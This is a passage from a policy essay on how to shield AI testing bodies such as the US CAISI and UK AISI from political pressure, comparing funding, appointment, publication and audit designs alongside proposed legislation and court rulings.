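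Party ties here include having stood for election, worked for a politician or belonged to the party. They do not prove that an appointee took orders, and a former politician may resist a minister better than a timid scientist would. The share of appointees with ties to a governing party also varied by country, from half in Austria to none in Denmark and Finland. A rule that works in Denmark may therefore work largely because Danish politicians do not try to get round it.

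None of this shows that independence produces good decisions. Britain's Financial Services Authority was highly independent both on paper and in practice, yet many people blamed it for failing to prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

### Who legislates for independence?

All these comparisons have a selection problem, because governments choose how much protection to give. A government that respects experts may both pass a strong law protecting an agency's independence and leave the agency alone. The law would then look effective even if it did nothing.

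But selection can also work in the opposite direction. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) offers two reasons why governments give protection: investors or the public do not trust their promises, or governments fear that rivals will take power and undo their policies. In both cases, protection would be strongest where politicians are most likely to interfere. The Japanese opposition's changes to the NRA bill may illustrate the second reason, since they limited what the government of the day could do.

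In an invented example, without a law, trusted governments interfere in 5% of important decisions and distrusted ones in 20%. A law always halves interference.

| Which governments pass the law? | Interference with the law | Interference without it | What the law appears to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted ones | 2.5% | 20% | Cuts interference by seven-eighths |
| Distrusted ones | 10% | 5% | Doubles interference |

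There is some sign of the second pattern in the European data. In Gilardi's scores, regulators in Italy had more than twice as much formal independence as those in Germany, although Italy is not known for keeping politics out of public bodies. In Hanretty and Koop's data, the simple correlation between legal protection and actual independence was almost zero (0.03). The positive effect appeared only after they adjusted for the rule of law and other differences between countries, so the best estimate of the effect of legal protection depends on how well those adjustments work.

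The same problem affects the finding on appointments. In countries where parties fill public posts with their supporters, governments may write strong laws to reassure people. Ennser-Jedenastik reduced this problem by comparing agencies within the same country, and the link remained. But a minister may give the most protection to the most important agencies, which parties most want to control.

### Which protections have the best evidence?

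Rules on appointment and dismissal have the most statistical support, partly because researchers have studied little else. Hanretty and Koop's *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* builds an index of legal independence from data on 175 agencies worldwide. The version they used for Western Europe gives about seven times as much weight to whether the head has a fixed term as to who controls the budget. Ennser-Jedenastik's index uses only rules about heads and board members. These studies therefore provide almost no evidence on whether protecting an agency's budget keeps it independent.

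In most of the political replacements that Hanretty and Koop found, the government declined to renew the head's appointment rather than dismissing them. In Portugal, for example, the government did not reappoint the head of the competition authority after he had clashed with ministers over his treatment of former state-owned utilities. A single long term removes this threat because the head cannot be reappointed anyway. A fixed term also needs a limit on early dismissal, as McEntarfer's case shows, and someone other than the minister should have a say in choosing the successor.

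The evidence on budgets comes from two cases. In Hungary, the government disabled an expert body through its funding without abolishing it. The Australian green lender described earlier kept lending under a hostile government because the law had already committed its money. Two cases do not settle the matter, but the mechanism is easy to understand, since a body that loses all its staff is unlikely to remain independent.

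No large study has measured the effect of duties to publish, but the labour bureau and the OBR are fairly good evidence that they work, because both faced a government that disliked their numbers or wanted to avoid them. The duty worked best where the date was fixed in advance and did not depend on a minister's request. Fixing a date would be harder for AI tests, since developers decide when a model is ready, but a rule could require publication within a set time after each test ends.

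Outside allies are the least studied protection and perhaps the most useful. They can be legislators, foreign counterparts or people who rely on the body's work. When the head of Norway's financial regulator left in 1992 after a dispute with his board and the finance ministry, the post stayed empty until parliament reaffirmed the regulator's independence. Maggetti found that regulators active in European networks were the most independent from the industries they oversaw, and suggested that such networks provide information and potential allies. But an ally needs leverage over the government concerned. Eurostat's support for Greece's deficit figures mattered because Greece needed Europe's money, whereas AISI has no comparable leverage over Washington if CAISI stops publishing.

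## What would a more independent design look like, and what would it cost?

Legislators are considering reforms that would make AI testing more permanent and, in some versions, much better funded, but would do little to free it from ministers. The leading American bill would write CAISI into law but still let the Commerce Secretary choose and dismiss its director. A committee of British MPs wants a regulator with strong powers over AI companies, but AISI would still work for ministers. Testers could be better protected from ministers, but they would tend to lose influence, accountability to voters or access to secret information.

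### The American bills

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the main sponsor of H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

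The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), now before the House Science Committee, would keep CAISI inside NIST but give it legal duties. The director would have to evaluate American systems as well as those of foreign adversaries, which matters because CAISI's published reports have concentrated on Chinese models. The director would also have a right to join White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council, both of which would help with CAISI's lack of influence.

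The bill offers much less protection from the Commerce Secretary, who would appoint the director through the head of NIST. It sets no term of office and no limits on dismissal. The Secretary would also appoint the staff. The director would decide whether to publish. That is better than letting the Secretary decide, but a director who can lose the job at any time may not feel free to decide independently.

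Companies would gain some control over publication too, because the centre would need their consent to release information they had supplied. It is unclear whether this covers the results of a test on an unreleased model. If it does, a company could block the report the public most needed.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress gave the centre for 2026. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to vote the money each year. Obernolte proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that capped what the committee could authorise.

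Earlier that month, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had gone further in a discussion draft. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) proposed $100 million a year for three years and a system of private auditors that CAISI would license. The table compares the two texts by the channels through which a ministry can apply pressure.

| Channel | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft |
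|---|---|---|
| Director | Secretary appoints; no fixed term or limit on dismissal | The same |
| Budget | $20 million a year, if Congress votes it | $100 million a year, if Congress votes it, plus fees |
| Remit | Set in law, but expires after five years | Set in law, but expires after three years |
| Publication | Director may publish evaluations | Director must publish summaries of audit findings, with redactions |
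| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary testing by CAISI; compulsory private audits |
| Staff | Secretary appoints | Secretary appoints |
| Place in government | Inside NIST | Inside Commerce but outside NIST |

The draft has three useful features that H.R. 9363 lacks. The fees would go into an account that the director could spend from without a yearly vote. The director would write the annual report to Congress instead of the Secretary. Developers would have to publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk when they released a new frontier model, so the public would get some information that did not pass through a ministry. State attorneys general who joined the scheme could sue developers that broke these rules, even if the federal government chose not to.

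But the draft would also override some state AI laws, and Transformer reported in the summer that this had left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

### Why a statute would not be enough

Transformer argues that writing CAISI into law would help to insulate it from political influence. It would help protect CAISI from abolition, and would partly protect its remit, because a Secretary could no longer rewrite its purpose with a press release. But H.R. 9363 would probably not have prevented any of the main events at CAISI in 2026. The government could still have replaced both directors, deleted the web page and asked staff to answer to the White House. A director told to stop publishing could have resisted, but would have had no protection for doing so.

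An office inside a department normally takes orders from the head of the department unless the law makes an exception. To protect testing, a statute would have to forbid the Secretary from requiring or preventing a particular test or report, as the Australian green lender's Act did for particular investments. H.R. 9363 contains no such rule. It provides only that the Secretary "may" study whether CAISI should become a separate agency within Commerce, so a Secretary who liked the present arrangement could skip the study.

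The next Congress could write a stronger bill but might struggle to pass it. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. President Trump opposes binding AI regulation and would have reason to veto a bill that limited his own officials' control over testing. Supporters could attach such limits to a bill he needs, but he could bargain to remove them.

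### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress could still try to give CAISI's director a fixed term and allow dismissal only for misconduct, but the Supreme Court has made such protection much less reliable. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed this only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but he claimed none of these and told them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

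On 29 June 2026 the Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three, as National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains. The Court held that the limits on removing commissioners were unconstitutional and overruled almost all of Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 decision on which independent agencies had relied. It kept only the observation that the president's removal power need not cover an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

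A body that only tests and publishes might try to use this exception. H.R. 9363 would give CAISI's director no regulatory or enforcement authority, which supports using it. But the director would also run part of an executive department, sign agreements with companies and carry out classified work for the government, and a court could well regard that as executive power. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the director would license auditors, set fees by regulation and refer cases to the attorney general. The exception seems very unlikely to cover that job. The powers that would make companies take CAISI seriously would therefore also weaken Congress's case for protecting its director.

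The director's modest rank might make it easier to protect them from dismissal. In United States v. Perkins (1886), the Court let Congress restrict department heads' power to dismiss junior officers they had appointed. It is uncertain how much this ruling would protect the head of a testing centre today.

Trump v. Slaughter was about dismissal, so Congress can still commit money in advance, set deadlines for publication and require a Secretary who dismisses a director to explain the decision to a committee. These measures matter more now that a fixed term may not protect a director from dismissal.

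### A British regulator separate from AISI

Britain has no equivalent constitutional obstacle. Parliament can protect an official however it likes, although a later Parliament can repeal the protection. In January 2025 the government promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), but no bill followed. The stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, not to protect it from ministers.

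The proposal MPs made on 18 November 2026 is also mainly about companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's expertise but points out that it is not a regulator. AISI has no guarantee of getting access to models, being told about incidents, or receiving a response when it disagrees with a company about safety.

According to the Society for Computers and Law, the committee would have ministers decide how much risk society should accept, AISI supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator enforce the limits. The regulator could demand independent verification of a company's safety claims, pause risky training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing Labour party, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the plan as an opposition attack.

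This division follows the distinction between general and case direction quite closely. Deciding how much danger is acceptable is a political judgement, and the committee insists that those who make it answer to Parliament. The regulator decides whether a particular model exceeds that limit. Keeping AISI separate also preserves some of the trust that voluntary testing depends on, though companies will know that AISI's evidence may reach a body that can punish them.

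However, none of the ten gaps the committee identified concerns ministers' control over AISI. If ministers withheld an AISI finding, they could set a limit based on evidence the public had not seen. The regulator would make this harder, because it could order its own verification and might find the same fault. But it would be a much weaker check if ministers could also choose and dismiss its head.

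Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights prefers a single independent oversight body, which would set codes of practice, monitor harms and impose sanctions (ITPro). One body would be simpler for the public to deal with, but a hostile minister could weaken oversight by cutting a single budget.

### The ARIA precedent

Britain has already created a research body with unusually strong protection from ministers. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 set up ARIA to fund speculative science. Under the Act, ministers can direct ARIA only on grounds of national security, and they cannot dissolve it in its first ten years. They still appoint its chair and decide the size of its grant, so they can put pressure on it through its leadership and budget.

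The ten-year rule would suit AISI well, since the prime minister could reorganise it in July 2026 without asking Parliament. The rule on directions would need rewriting, because national security is seldom relevant to a grant for speculative science but is highly relevant to whether a model can help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon. With ARIA's wording, ministers would keep the power to stop most of AISI's important reports on national security grounds.

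ARIA is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The government justified the exemption as a way to spare a small agency paperwork, but it would be a bad exemption for a testing body, because information requests are one of the few ways outsiders can find out about a missing report.

### Private auditors

Another way to avoid relying on a ministry is to let organisations outside government do the testing, which American legislators call independent verification organisations. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028. California has created an official status that auditors can apply for, but does not require anyone to hire them. This approach is attractive because a minister would find it harder to silence several private testers in different states than one public tester.

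The auditors may instead depend on the companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) observes that outside evaluations usually happen because a developer invites or pays for them, so the developer controls the terms. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access, which should let them see far more than they could from outside. But the paper reports that disputes over publishing the evaluators' findings already threaten their independence.

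Rif Saurous of the testing non-profit METR described a milder form of the problem to California's senate. He said auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). An expert panel that advised Governor Gavin Newsom has suggested that state officials, instead of the companies, could choose the auditor for each evaluation.

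It matters who picks the auditor. Suppose five auditors are qualified, and each has an independent 50% chance of failing a borderline model. If an official picks one at random, the model fails half the time. If the company can find out which auditors would pass the model and pick one of them, the model fails only when all five would fail it, which happens about 3% of the time. Real auditors would probably agree more often, so the company would gain less from choosing.

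If officials choose the auditors, however, the ministry regains some of the influence that private testing was supposed to remove. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the director of CAISI could suspend or revoke an auditor's licence, and the Secretary could dismiss the director. An auditor might then have to please both the company and the ministry. Assigning auditors by lottery would reduce both pressures, provided officials could not easily remove an inconvenient auditor from the pool.

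The pool of evaluators is also small. The November paper notes that evaluators and company staff often share social networks and ideas about which risks matter, which could produce a "monoculture". It proposes that auditors record their plan before testing and that a neutral arbitrator settle disputes about access. If a company withheld too much, the auditor could report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion, rather than pass the company. The public would get a statement of every evaluation's scope, result and limits. The full report would go to the company and the body that oversees auditors, and also to the relevant regulator or court if the company had to correct something.

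### Comparing the general options

Several reforms would work with either a public tester or private ones. The table lists each reform's intended effect on ministerial pressure and its main drawback.

| Option | Pressure it reduces | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year funding | Threats to next year's budget | Locks in a sum that may prove too small or be wasted |
| Levy on developers | Dependence on the ministry's budget | Gives companies a claim to influence |
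| Several sponsoring ministries | One minister's control over money | Slower decisions and unclear responsibility |
| Reporting to the legislature | Ministers' control over the head and reports | Weaker access to secrets and officials |
| Publish-or-explain duty | Quiet suppression and delay | May discourage companies from volunteering models |
| Separate bodies for compute and testing | Using one service to punish the other | Two sets of staff and managers |

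Multi-year funding is the simplest of these, but a fixed sum is risky because AI changes quickly. If the cost of testing rose by 20% a year, $20 million in the fifth year would buy only what $9.6 million buys in the first. With an annual budget, a legislature can raise funding after an alarming discovery. A sensible compromise would guarantee a minimum for several years and let the legislature add to it.

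A levy can provide that minimum without taxpayers' money. Under the Great American AI Act draft, CAISI could charge licensed auditors and developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, up to the cost of its work. If five developers split a cost of $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million, which is about 4% of revenue for a developer just above the threshold and a trivial share for the largest. Charging in proportion to revenue would be fairer but would make CAISI more dependent on the biggest developers for funding.

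The form of the charge matters more than its size. A fee for each test would give the tester a reason to be lenient, because a developer that expected harsh treatment might submit fewer models. A compulsory yearly charge would avoid this problem, because the developer would owe the same amount whatever the tester found. Companies would still lobby over how the money was spent, and the legislature would lose some of its control over spending.

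The Californian panel has suggested using industry money for compute as well, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. If companies spent $50 million a year on audits, a 10% surcharge would raise $5 million, enough for 2.5 million GPU hours at $2 each. The surcharge would also make audits more expensive, which could discourage companies from getting them, since the state does not require audits. A charge on developers' revenue would avoid this.

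The benefit of sharing sponsorship between ministries depends on which ones share it. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. Each of those departments has its own conflict of interest. The Energy Department, for example, has useful expertise in national security but also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Two sponsors with different interests could limit each other's influence, though a president or prime minister can overrule both.

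### Publish or explain

A publish-or-explain duty would require the tester to release each result within a set time, or to announce that it was withholding the result and why. The earlier example of 1,000 models shows how much the announcement alone would help. In that example, 180 of the 220 adverse reports concerned dangerous models. When the ministry secretly suppressed half of the adverse reports, any model without a report had a 12.4% chance of being dangerous.

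If the institute had to list the 110 models whose results it was withholding, readers could work out that about 90 of them, or 82%, were dangerous. The chance that any one of the other 780 models without an adverse report was dangerous would fall back to 2.6%. The ministry could still hide the details, but readers would get most of the warning.

That is also the duty's weakness, because the list might tell an attacker which models to try. The institute could disguise the dangerous ones by also temporarily withholding some favourable results. If it added 110 randomly chosen favourable results, about 42% of the models on the list would be dangerous, so readers would still get a warning, but a much vaguer one.

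The security exception therefore needs its own rules. A named official could sign each decision to withhold, the decision could expire after a few months unless renewed, and a legislative committee with security clearance could read the full report. These rules would create a record of who asked for secrecy and when, which investigators have lacked at CAISI, but they would not stop a minister determined to misuse the exception.

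A strict duty to publish results may also lead developers to refuse tests when they can. It would therefore work best alongside a legal right of access, like the one British MPs want. Without such a right, the tester could agree the terms of publication with each developer beforehand and publish those terms.

### Answering to the legislature

A testing body could sit outside the executive branch, like the US Government Accountability Office. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her early. However, the Supreme Court ruled in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) that Congress cannot give executive powers to an official whom it can remove. So a testing office with this design could run tests and publish the results, but it could not license auditors or punish companies.

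It would also have less to offer developers, who might see little reason to give unreleased models to an office with no say over regulation. Legislators, especially those whose voters work for AI companies, have their own interests too. A cheaper alternative is to leave the testers where they are and have them send every completed report to a committee in confidence. This would make it risky for a minister to suppress a report, without cutting the testers off from government.

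The case for separating compute allocation from testing is fairly strong, because an allocator mainly has to resist requests for favours, while a tester mainly has to resist pressure to withhold findings. The House science committee already treats the two separately, and on the day it approved the CAISI bill it also voted 29–0 to write the National AI Research Resource into law. The tester would need a guaranteed share of public computing time so that it didn't have to ask the allocator for it.

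### What distance would cost

AISI's experience suggests that a tester might lose influence over ministers by moving further from them. After AISI's letter on the growing risks, the prime minister announced a new cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street. AISI will also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and he is offering its expertise to other countries. An institute that answered only to Parliament might have written a franker letter, but it would probably have found it harder to get the prime minister to act on it.

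Access to classified information is a more practical problem. An outside body would need cleared staff, secure buildings and formal agreements to get intelligence that an internal unit may receive routinely. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI carry out classified evaluations, but a non-profit doing the same work would depend on a ministry for its clearances. One solution is for an internal team to handle weapons and intelligence while an outside body tests everything else. The public would then get an independent opinion on many risks, but not on those that ministers have most reason to keep secret.

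The loss of democratic control is harder to measure. A testing body with a protected head, its own income and a free choice of subjects could spend years on risks that voters care little about, or keep using a method that other scientists had rejected, and nobody could easily correct it. Elected ministers should be able to change its priorities, and perhaps even overrule its decisions about what to publish, provided they do so in writing and tell the legislature. These conditions would do very little to hinder a minister with a good reason.
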